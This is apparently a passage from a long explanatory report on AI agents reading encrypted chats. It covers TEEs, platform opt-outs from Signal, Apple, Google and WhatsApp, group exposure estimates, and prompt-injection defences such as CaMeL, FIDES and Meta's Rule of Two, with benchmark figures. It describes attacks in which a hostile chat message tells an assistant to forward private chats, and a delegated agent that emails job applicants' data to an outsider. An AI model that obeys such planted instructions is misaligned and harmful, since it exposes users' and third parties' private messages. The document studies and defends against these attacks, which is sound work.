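Suppose Meta ran Bob's agent in a flawless TEE, with tools for reading his chats and sending messages. Mallory writes to Bob. Bob's phone encrypts Mallory's message for the TEE along with Alice's, and the TEE decrypts both and puts them into the same context window. If the model mistakes Mallory's text for a request, it may send Alice's messages to Mallory. The attestation report would still be correct, because the server would be running exactly the software Meta had published, which lets the model send messages.

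A TEE protects the agent from the people who run the server, but Mallory doesn't need access to the server because Bob's phone delivers the hostile message.

NCC's auditors found a mild form of this problem in WhatsApp's summaries. Someone who joined a group late, and so couldn't see its earlier messages, might have been able to make a summary include a link that would reveal the conversation to an outsider. NCC rated the risk low, and Meta fixed it. The auditors thought the worst a hostile message could otherwise do was cause a false summary, because the model had no access to sensitive functions. So Bob was protected mainly by the model's lack of tools, and an ordinary server could have restricted the model in the same way.

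Meta argues in its white paper that prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders because features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. That fairly describes a summary that only Bob sees, but not web search, which the paper says sends queries out of the TEE in plaintext. Meta evidently sees the risk, since it gives prompt injection as one reason for limiting each request to five queries.

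Private processing may make such attacks harder to detect. A service that stores nothing can still screen each message inside the TEE, but its engineers can't search past messages for attacks that the screening missed. They would have to wait for a victim to notice and report one.

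## Can apps and users keep agents out of private chats?

Private processing limits what a company can learn after an agent has sent it Alice's messages. Stopping the agent from getting the messages at all would be simpler. Signal has tried this since 2025, and Apple, Google and WhatsApp now have settings for it too. Most of these settings block one or two of the ways an agent can get the plaintext, on one person's device.

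### Signal's block on Windows

Signal introduced its first block on 21 May 2025 to stop Microsoft's Recall from saving screenshots of chats. Microsoft had given developers no simple way to exclude an app from Recall, so Signal set a digital rights management (DRM) flag on its own window (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). Video apps use this Windows flag to protect films, and it keeps a window out of every screenshot.

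The flag blocks Bob's own screenshots as well as Recall's. If he screenshots a chat to save a restaurant's address, the image shows an empty window. jlund also warned that screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor eyesight might not work properly. Bob can turn the block off, but Signal first shows a warning and makes him confirm. Signal advises people to switch off Recall, or set it to ignore Signal, before turning off the block.

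Microsoft could exclude content from Recall when it wanted to. It already left out private browser windows by default, and jlund argued that private messages deserve at least the same care.

### Why iPhones, Android phones and Macs differ

On 20 November 2026 Signal announced similar protection for phones. On iOS 27 it blocks screenshots unless the user turns off the "Block Siri AI" setting. The block also covers the thumbnails shown when someone switches between apps. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Pogorelec (2026) describes trying to take a screenshot with the protection on and getting only Signal's logo on a white background.

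A permanent block on screenshots would have worked badly on Android. On many phones other than Google's Pixel, an app that has disabled screenshots can't reliably detect when the user tries to take one. The screenshot would fail, and Signal couldn't display a message explaining why. So Signal turns on its Screen security setting when it detects an AI assistant's request to read the screen. The setting then blocks all screenshots until the user turns it off.

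A prompt lets the user reverse this immediately. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, which cites the app's source code, the prompt then doesn't appear again for 90 days. Someone who dismisses it in a hurry may forget there was a choice. The protection also depends on detecting the assistant, and *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that Signal can't cover every Android device. Users can turn on Screen security themselves, even if no assistant has triggered it.

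Signal found no reliable way for an app to block screenshots on the Mac. macOS protects windows only against continuous screen recording, but most agents take single screenshots. Users can exclude Signal in Siri's settings, but that doesn't affect agents from other companies.

### What the block leaves open

Blocking screenshots doesn't stop agents from getting the text in other ways. In the Reuters test on Android, Muse read Signal messages from notifications, and it could have done so even with Screen security on. Users can prevent this by setting Signal to hide message text in notifications, but they then have to open the app to read their messages.

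Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, documented way to opt an app out of AI access. The opt-out would cover the screen, files, notifications and other system features, and leave the app's main functions intact. She also asks for technical documentation of what the agents read and where the data goes. She thinks private cloud processing would satisfy neither request, because Apple and Google would still decide how much privacy people get.

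A proper opt-out would be much better than a screenshot block, because Bob could save the restaurant's address while Gemini still couldn't read the chat. But it is less clear who should control the opt-out. If Bob is blind and relies on Gemini to read his messages aloud, an opt-out that only Signal could change would take away his access. If he could override it, Alice would again depend on his choice. Signal's current block makes this compromise, since it is on by default and each user can turn it off.

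Apple did not immediately respond when Smalley asked about Signal's criticism, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment. But Whittaker said she was cautiously optimistic because Google and Apple were talking with Signal about how their assistants should treat private apps. She also wants tools against agents such as Muse, which are made by neither the messaging app's developer nor the operating system's. An opt-out that covered only Siri AI and Gemini would not stop such agents.

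### Apple's Excluded Apps

Apple answered part of this demand in October 2026, before Signal announced its block. iOS 27.2 added an Excluded Apps list, which stops Siri, Search and suggestions from using the apps on it. The list replaced an older set of controls, according to MacRumors' *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps* (2026). Klosowski (2026) welcomed the list in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, noting that EFF had asked earlier in the year for people to be able to keep the system's AI out of an app, even if they lost some features.

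If a user excludes a messaging app from Siri, Siri can't read that app's messages aloud or reply to them for the user. *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the exclusion setting in iOS 27.2, adds that Siri stops answering questions about whatever the app has on the screen. When Siri AI first came out, neither users nor developers could stop it from reading the screen in individual apps.

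The Excluded Apps list is empty until Bob adds something to it. The same update let Siri AI use more of his data, including photos attached to messages, and remember past conversations. If he installed the update and left the settings alone, Siri could access more than before. The list also applies only to Apple's own software, so it doesn't stop an agent that Bob installs himself.

### Apple's new permissions for Mac agents

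Apple is changing the Mac's permissions to deal with such agents. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the changes in a November test version of macOS 27.3. Apple split one broad permission, Device Control and Data Access, into two: Accessibility, and System & App Protection Override. Users can now limit an agent to particular apps or folders and make it ask for access each time. Bob could let an agent use his calendar and browser but not Signal.

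When one app controls another through the override permission, an indicator appears in the menu bar. Some early testers reported that they couldn't hide it, and one found this especially annoying for apps that already had permission, such as window managers. This is a nuisance, but the indicator would be much less useful if an agent's maker could persuade people to hide it. The new version also warns users more strongly before they give an app full disk access, according to Pandey (2026), in *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access*.

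The changes apply only to new requests. If someone gave Muse wide access in September, Muse keeps it after the update unless they revoke it in the settings. Asking each time also has a weakness, because an agent that handles messages all day may ask so often that Bob starts pressing "allow" without reading the requests.

Apple is making an exception for assistive apps, whose developers will be able to apply to Apple for a special approval, called an entitlement, that lets new users set up the app under the old rules. For now, known apps keep their existing behaviour without one. This is a sensible way to tell a screen reader from an AI agent, since Apple can consider each app's purpose. But some people will want an agent because they are disabled. A person who can't use a keyboard may need one that can operate every app, and Apple will have to decide whether its maker qualifies.

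### Google's switches

Gemini has two switches for automatic screen reading, one for the text on the screen and one for screenshots, and both apply to every app. Bob can't let Gemini read a map while keeping it out of Signal, so he has to turn off automatic screen reading everywhere or rely on Signal's own block. Even with both switches off, the manual "Ask about…" command still works.

Google's Connected Apps list lets users choose which apps to connect to Gemini, and none is connected until they agree. Signal doesn't support these connections, so Gemini can't open its chats that way. However, one item on the list, Device Assistance, lets Gemini read notifications, including Signal's. Gemini also needs Device Assistance for basic jobs such as setting a timer, and EFF suspects that most people have it on. Someone who agreed to it so they could set timers may therefore have also given Gemini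 access to their friends' messages. EFF wants Google to let people turn off both screen reading and notification access for individual apps.

### WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy

The settings from Apple and Google apply to one person's device. In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy, which applies to everyone in a chat. When Alice turns it on, WhatsApp stops Bob from exporting the conversation, automatically saving its photos and videos to his phone, or using its messages with WhatsApp's AI features. Message summaries don't work in that chat, even if he has turned them on.

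WhatsApp can enforce this because it controls the app on both phones and runs the AI features. It doesn't control the rest of Bob's phone. At launch the setting didn't block screenshots, and Bob could still copy a message by hand. An agent that reads notifications gets the same text whether the setting is on or off.

Advanced Chat Privacy therefore protects well against WhatsApp's own AI but only weakly against anyone else's. Still, Alice and Bob can both see the WhatsApp setting, whereas Bob can turn off Signal's block on his phone without telling Alice.

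### Competition law and rival assistants

Stricter limits on agents can also conflict with competition law. The company that makes the operating system decides which assistants get deep access to it, and it usually has its own assistant to sell. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission used this law to order Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. Users would be able to start their preferred assistant by voice and have it carry out actions in apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The order covers 11 Android features (Sweezy, 2026, *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*). Google has until July 2027 to give other companies the same access to Android that Gemini has (Telecompaper, *Google given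 a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*).

Google objected that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass important safety protections. In September it appealed to the EU's General Court, arguing that the Android order and a separate one on search data would weaken privacy and create security risks (Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* gives its statement). An appeal doesn't suspend an EU order unless the court says so, and these cases often take years, so Google may have to open Android before the court rules.

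Google's warnings have some basis, though they should be treated with caution because Google benefits from keeping rivals out. Muse has already shown what an outside agent can do with broad permissions, and each new assistant on Bob's phone adds another company that might receive Alice's messages.

The order doesn't have to make private chats less private. If rivals must have the same access as Gemini, Google could let Signal block every assistant, including Gemini, and access would still be equal. An opt-out that blocked ChatGPT but not Gemini would be much harder to defend. Official access could also help Signal, because an assistant that uses a documented system feature should be easier to detect than one that relies on accessibility tools. The danger is that Google will open access in 2027 before building the opt-out.

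### The other people in the chat

Even if Alice hides her notifications, keeps Signal's Screen security on and installs no agent, her messages are still on Bob's phone. According to Signal's help page, Screen security doesn't stop someone else from taking a screenshot on their own device.

*Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted family group in which Uncle Dieter has his assistant summarise the conversation. The whole family loses its privacy because one relative uses an assistant for convenience. The same can happen in a political group or a company's chat. If Dieter reads Signal on a Mac, he doesn't have to change a setting, because the block doesn't exist there.

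The risk grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose each person has a 10 percent chance of running an agent that reads the chat, independently of everyone else. In a group of 20, Alice has 19 other people to worry about. The formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance that at least one of them runs such an agent:

$$P = 1-(1-0.1)^{19} \approx 0.86$$

Alice would be exposed to about two agents on average. The table gives the chance of at least one agent for other group sizes and levels of use.

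| People in the chat, including Alice | 1% use a reading agent | 10% use one | 30% use one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% | 76% |
| 20 | 17% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The 10 percent is an assumption, since nobody has published a good count of how many people let agents read their encrypted chats. What the agents do also matters, because one that summarises messages entirely on Dieter's phone counts as a reading agent here even though it sends nothing to a company.

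Real groups also differ from the formula because friends and colleagues tend to use the same products. In the extreme case, either all 19 of the others run an agent or none of them do. Each person still has a 10 percent chance of running one, but Alice's chance of meeting at least one agent falls from 86 percent to 10 percent. In that 10 percent of cases, though, agents on all 19 phones are reading the chat. Changing a default can have a similar effect, since one update can turn a feature on for most of the group at once.

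The table also shows why Signal's default matters so much. Alice can't change Dieter's settings, but Signal can set the default for both when they install the app. If Signal's block stopped nine out of ten reading agents, the share of people with an agent that still worked would drop from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the risk in a group of 20 would drop from 86 percent to 17 percent. For the risk to fall below 10 percent, no more than about one person in 180 could be running such an agent.

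### Asking everyone

Making agents opt-in would keep out agents that people never meant to use. It is probably the easiest improvement to enforce, because Apple, Google and Meta choose the default settings on their phones and apps, and anyone can buy a phone and check them. But opt-in requires consent only from the device's owner. Bob can agree to share his own messages with an agent, but he can't really agree to share Alice's. Wiretap and data protection laws run into the same problem.

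A messenger could instead require everyone's consent before an AI feature reads a chat. That would respect Alice's wishes but make the feature almost useless in large groups. If each member of a 20-person group has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, all of them will agree only about 12 percent of the time. The app would also have to ask again whenever someone joined, and decide what to do with older messages if a member changed their mind.

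Letting any member turn the feature off is more practical, and WhatsApp's setting works roughly like this. The feature stays available until someone does. But that person has to know about the setting, and in a family group may have to explain to relatives why one of them can't have summaries. In a workplace group, an employee may not want to be the one who turns off the manager's assistant.

An app could also attach the choice to each message. Alice would mark hers as off limits to AI, and Bob's agent would skip them. Everyone else could still use summaries, although a summary without her messages could be misleading. If Bob quoted her in his reply, the mark would have to apply to the quote too. A screenshot would lose the mark unless the operating system tracked where the image came from.

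Any of these rules would work for an AI feature inside the messenger, because the same company runs both. For Gemini, Siri AI or Muse, the messenger would have to pass the group's decision to the operating system, and the system would have to enforce it. The opt-out Whittaker wants could pass on that decision if Apple and Google built it. An agent that reads the screen through accessibility tools could still ignore the decision.

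Visible notices require less effort from people. Alice might see "Bob's assistant can read this chat" at the top of the screen before she typed anything about the clinic. She could then call him or leave out the clinic. Video-call apps already show a similar notice when a participant starts a recording. WhatsApp could easily show one when someone asks for one of its own summaries.

Signal's Android app already detects some assistants when they request access to the screen, so it could in principle warn everyone else in the chat. But the warning could expose private information about the person using the assistant, such as a disability if he uses it because he is losing his sight. Signal would also miss agents that read notifications or files. People might then take the absence of a warning as proof that no agent was reading the chat, which would be worse than having no warnings.

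Stronger enforcement would require Bob's phone to prove to Alice's that no agent could read the chat. Google's Play Integrity service already provides part of the technology, since it can tell an Android app whether other running apps might be capturing the screen or controlling the phone. Signal could refuse to show messages on a phone that failed such a check. But Signal would have to trust Google's verdict, and it would shut out people who use phones without Google's software, some of whom chose them for privacy. The check might also lock out people whose assistive tools look like agents. Bob could still photograph his screen with a second phone and give the picture to any AI assistant.

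So Alice has to rely partly on Bob's word. That may be enough in a small group of people who know each other. They can agree to keep agents out, help each other with the settings, and move the most sensitive conversations to a chat with fewer members. In a group of 200 activists, nobody can check every phone. If one member breaks the agreement, the others may find out only when something from the chat appears elsewhere.

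## Can an agent be built so that a hostile message cannot misuse it?

Settings can keep some agents out of Bob's chats. But an agent that books his dinners has to read what people send him, and Mallory can send him messages too. Developers can train the model to ignore Mallory's instructions more reliably. They can also assume that it will sometimes follow them, and design the rest of the agent so that this causes little harm.

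### Lower odds and fixed limits

Training, warnings in the developer's instructions, and filters that screen for attacks all make prompt injection less likely to work, but none of them rules it out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have defeated many of these defences by tailoring their attacks to each one.

A fixed limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model. If the program around Bob's agent blocks messages to everyone except Alice, nothing Mallory writes can make the agent message anyone else. Engineers call such limits deterministic because they give the same result every time. Apple told app developers in June 2026 that only deterministic controls provide security guarantees, according to NowSecure (2026).

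Fixed limits also make an agent less useful. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which more limited agents would still be useful. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

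### Least privilege and Meta's Rule of Two

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. An agent that summarises Alice's messages doesn't need to be able to send messages. Least privilege helps less when the job requires a tool that can be misused. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a deceived agent can send private data in an ordinary-looking email if its sandbox lets it send email.

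Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent meet no more than two of the three conditions for theft within one session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's third condition also covers any action that changes something.

If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

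Meta's example is an email assistant, but Bob has much the same options for his chats. His agent could read only messages from close friends, but this protection fails if Mallory takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards Mallory's text. It could work without any private data, but then it couldn't book dinner from a chat. Or it could read everything but send messages only to people Bob trusts, or only after he has checked the draft.

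An agent's abilities can also change during a session. Bob's agent could look up nearby options, then lose its internet access before it reads the chat and recommends a restaurant. Bob would have to make the booking himself.

Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Muse, which Meta launched the following year, is close to being such an agent. It meets all three of the rule's conditions, so it needs supervision under the rule.

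### Keeping the planner away from the messages

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. One model, the planner, receives Bob's request and can use tools, but never sees the messages' contents. The other, the reader, sees the messages but has no tools, so it can't act on the deception if Mallory deceives it. An ordinary program passes values between them in named containers. If the reader finds an address in a chat, for example, the planner can tell the program to send a confirmation to ADDRESS without seeing the address itself.

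Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this design and five others. The table applies all six to Bob's phone.

| Pattern | How it would work for Bob | What a hostile message could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read incoming messages |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads a message | Change the text of a planned message |
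| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns, for example, only yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles containers that only the reader can look into | Change what a container holds |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program before the agent opens any message | Change the values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The agent deletes Bob's request, and anything he pasted into it, before writing its answer | Affect the steps before the deletion |

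An action selector is the safest of these, but it isn't allowed to read the chat, so it couldn't book a dinner arranged there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns suitable for a booking assistant.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), the fullest version of the two-model design. The planner sees Bob's request and a description of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. Whenever the program needs to extract something from a text, the interpreter gives the text to the reader.

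The interpreter also attaches a record to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, the record lists the value's sources and who may read the value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy, a set of rules about which data may go where.

The fixed program gives CaMeL a property called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches the agent follows, but can't add a new one. If the program says to book a table when Alice is free and to ask her for another day when she isn't, a hostile message could make the agent choose the wrong action, but couldn't make it open Bob's bank account.

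### Mallory in the dinner chat

Suppose Alice, Bob and Mallory are planning Thursday evening in a group chat. Bob tells his agent to book dinner, check his private chat with Alice for what she needs, and send the details to everyone who is coming. Mallory has posted a message in the group instructing any assistant that reads it to forward Bob's other chats to Mallory.

The planner hasn't seen that message when it writes the program, which in simplified form looks like this:

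```
group   = read_chat("Thursday group")
private = read_chat("Alice")
coming  = ask_reader("Who is coming?", group)
needs   = ask_reader("What does Alice need?", private)
place   = search_restaurants(needs)
details = ask_reader("Write up the plan.", group, private, place)
book(place, needs)
send_message(coming, details)
```

1. The interpreter fetches both chats. It records that Alice, Bob and Mallory may read the group, and that only Alice and Bob may read the private chat.
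2. The reader processes the group chat, including Mallory's message. Even if it obeys, it has no tool for opening or forwarding a chat. The program has no line that opens Bob's chats with anyone else, so those stay closed.
3. Mallory's text could still influence the values that the program uses. Suppose the reader lists Mallory as a guest and copies Alice's message about the clinic into the details.
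4. Before sending, the interpreter checks who may read the details. They draw on both chats, so only Alice and Bob may. Mallory is among the recipients, and the interpreter refuses to send the message.

CaMeL needs both protections here. The fixed program stops the agent from opening the other chats, and the policy check stops a step that Bob did ask for from sending Alice's private message to Mallory.

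The same check would also block messages that Bob wants to send. If his friend Carol were in the group and coming to dinner, the interpreter would block the agent from sending her the details, because they draw on his private chat with Alice. Even a message with only the restaurant's name might be blocked, because the agent chose the restaurant partly based on what Alice wrote.

The booking raises a similar problem. The restaurant isn't in the private chat, so a strict policy would stop the agent from mentioning nuts on the form. Someone has to decide in advance which facts a restaurant may learn, and a policy that lets any restaurant learn them offers little protection against a dishonest one. Bob could instead decide each time, but Alice isn't consulted under any of these policies.

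### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Microsoft's FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is untrusted if either source is. Only people who may read both sources may read *z*:

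$$\mathrm{readers}(z)=\mathrm{readers}(x)\cap\mathrm{readers}(y)$$

A confidentiality policy then lets the agent send *z* to a set of recipients *R* only if all of them are on that list:

$$R\subseteq\mathrm{readers}(z)$$

Private messaging suits this method well, because the app already knows who is in each chat and could supply the list of readers automatically.

The policy also catches mistakes that involve no attacker. When Carol, as Bob's manager, asked why he was leaving early, his agent told her about Alice's clinic appointment. Only Alice and Bob may read Alice's message, and only Bob and Carol may read Carol's question. An answer based on both may go only to Bob, so under the policy the agent would not be able to send it to Carol. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a similar example of a colleague asking about sales figures he isn't yet allowed to see. Its prototype for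 Microsoft Teams looks up the members of a channel before posting there. If the agent has been reading untrusted text and some members aren't allowed to read the message, it asks the user first.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES also lets its planner look inside a container. After that, the planner's decisions count as untrusted, and the policy can block sensitive actions for the rest of the task. The planner can avoid this by having the reader answer a question with only a few permitted answers. For example, it can ask whether Thursday suits Alice and get back only yes or no. Mallory may cause the wrong answer, but she cannot fit an instruction into a yes or no.

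Labels track the data an agent copies much better than the information its actions reveal. Suppose the agent phones a restaurant only if Alice has mentioned an allergy. The call reveals something about her message even if the agent says nothing about it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions, because a rule strict enough to do so would block too much useful work. FIDES therefore guarantees less than the formal definition of confidentiality that E2EE has to meet. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL has a related flaw, in that its interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when untrusted text has indirectly determined it.

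### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Researchers place hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads, then count how often the agent follows them.

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo on GPT-4o. Against an agent with no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES allowed 21 without its policy checks and none with them. The best filter-type defence allowed 20.

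That zero depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and excluded those where the policy had blocked or permitted the action, or where the attack had only changed some text. Their policies worked as written, but a person who received the altered text might still care about the change.

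The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must read the data before it can know what to do.

| Setting | No defence | Policy checks alone | FIDES with checks | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
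| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Without a defence, the agent completed about 84 percent of the tasks, averaged over the four settings. With FIDES, it completed 50 percent. In Slack, the setting closest to private chats, FIDES cut the completion rate roughly in half. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused the containers. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, the agent completed 68 percent of the travel tasks under FIDES, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o.

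*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL more favourably, saying that it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with "comparable task performance". But Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30 percent of tasks. The more recent tests of CaMeL also showed a substantial loss, though it was smaller for better models.

### Agents that give work to other agents

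Bob's agent might ask one agent to search his chats and another to send the invitations. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that delegating tasks this way can defeat CaMeL even if every agent uses it.

A group of three CaMeL agents was asked to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database that held the applications also contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, and that agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. It wrote a new program that also emailed the applicants' information to an outsider.

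The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses two channels between agents. The second agent's planner receives only the trusted request, while anything from a tool travels separately in containers. The interpreter enforces this separation.

The researchers then tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

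| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The researchers set no security policies in these tests, so the improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planners. The results are impressive for the two models that were easiest to attack, but they can't show any benefit for GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against assuming GPT-5.5 is immune, since attacks designed for a particular model may work better. The argument for using CaMeL with the best models is that its protection doesn't depend on how well they resist attacks.

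On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and Multi-CaMeL lowered their rate by less than one additional point. If the trend continues, confinement will reduce completion rates less as models get better at writing programs.

Multi-CaMeL works only if all the agents follow it. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but if Bob's agent contacts a restaurant's agent, Bob has no easy way to know how the restaurant's agent treats the text it receives.

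### Approval fatigue

When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask Bob whether to go ahead. Many agents already ask before every consequential action, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. Microsoft says human approval "scales poorly", which is one reason it wants to use labels to decide routine cases.

Kolluri and colleagues measured how much labels can reduce the number of approval requests. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner information about the policies so it can look for a plan that needs no approval. The table shows their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, counting approvals only in tasks that the agent completed.

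| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Bob is more likely to read 17 requests than 48, though the tests didn't measure this. The researchers assumed that a person would review each request and reject anything harmful, so their results don't show how many attacks a tired user would let through.

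Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole text. If an email lists ten chores, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But a careless approval does more damage, because a hostile line in the email becomes trusted along with the rest. A short email is easy to check, but few people would carefully reread a group chat of several hundred messages before vouching for it.

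The wording of the request matters too. In SafeBreach's tests of Gemini, a harmless reply from the victim counted as consent to something else. With FIDES, the software controls when the request appears, so Mallory can't get the model to skip it. Kolluri and colleagues leave open how to stop an attacker from manipulating what the request shows the user, but they suggest including the labels and where the data came from. For example, Bob might see that Mallory's message supplied a recipient's name.

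### When the plan depends on the messages

Bob originally told his agent that everything it needed was in the chat. That instruction is convenient for Bob but hard for CaMeL to follow, because its planner has to write the program without seeing Alice's messages. The planner can include steps for likely cases, such as a different day or a special diet. But if Alice wrote, "Ask Priya, she knows a place," the program would probably have no step for asking Priya.

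Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the CaMeL agents' task failures. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a prompt injection also works by getting the agent to add steps because of what a message says. The software can't easily distinguish Alice's suggestion from Mallory's instruction, since both are requests from someone other than Bob. Bob would have to approve the new step, or decide beforehand that Alice may ask for certain things.

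Confinement works best when the agent's steps are the same whatever the messages say. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for approval, while attacks diverted the undefended agents in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and website. But the agents only had to comment on a post or upvote it, which they could do without reading the post.

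The browser test is still relevant to agents that operate a phone through accessibility tools. Kolluri and colleagues marked user-written text as untrusted and the website's own buttons as trusted. A phone agent could treat messages and buttons the same way if it can reliably tell them apart. Telling them apart would be harder with a screenshot, because a message can contain a picture of a button.

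### False content that changes no plan

Even if Bob's agent follows its program exactly, opens no other chats and sends nothing to Mallory, it may pass on Mallory's false claim that Alice has moved dinner to another address.

All these designs have this limit. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could make the reader produce an empty summary. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent sends someone's schedule to their boss, and text in the calendar can change what the boss reads but not who receives the message. Meta likewise says that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

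A stricter policy could require that the content of a message or booking also come from a trusted source. The agent then couldn't use a time or place from a chat without Bob's approval. This policy would be safer, but Bob would do most of the booking himself.

A less restrictive remedy is to show Bob the source of the new address. The interpreter already records where each value came from, so the agent could tell him that Mallory supplied the address and that Alice hadn't mentioned it. This wouldn't help if Mallory had taken over Alice's account, but then Mallory could have deceived Bob without an agent.

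### What developers have released

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats its contents as trusted and public. This would be serious in a messaging agent, because Mallory's messages would count as trusted and Alice's as public. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

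GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, an agent for programmers, also has experimental support for these labels, but so far only for some tools. Microsoft says that anyone connecting a new service to its labelling software has to provide a labelling function and a policy for each tool. Developers can use ready-made policies for some tools.

Google combines fixed limits in Chrome's AI agent with a second model that reviews each proposed action and can veto it. According to 9to5Google, the second model is harder to deceive because it sees only information about the action and none of the web pages. Google also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. The agent asks for confirmation at some points, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The reviewing model can still make mistakes, so it offers less certainty than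 CaMeL's fixed program, but it can handle tasks that nobody planned in detail.

These products are for programming and web browsing, but a phone assistant that reads private chats needs the protection at least as much. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that the new Siri meets all three conditions for theft. Crosley says in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* that Apple recommends fixed limits as the baseline and model-based defences as reinforcement. That advice was for other developers and doesn't show how Siri AI itself handles a hostile message.

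### The company that runs the model

CaMeL and FIDES rely on the tools being trustworthy. They are meant to stop a hostile message that arrives through a genuine WhatsApp connector, but not a malicious connector like the one Invariant Labs tested.

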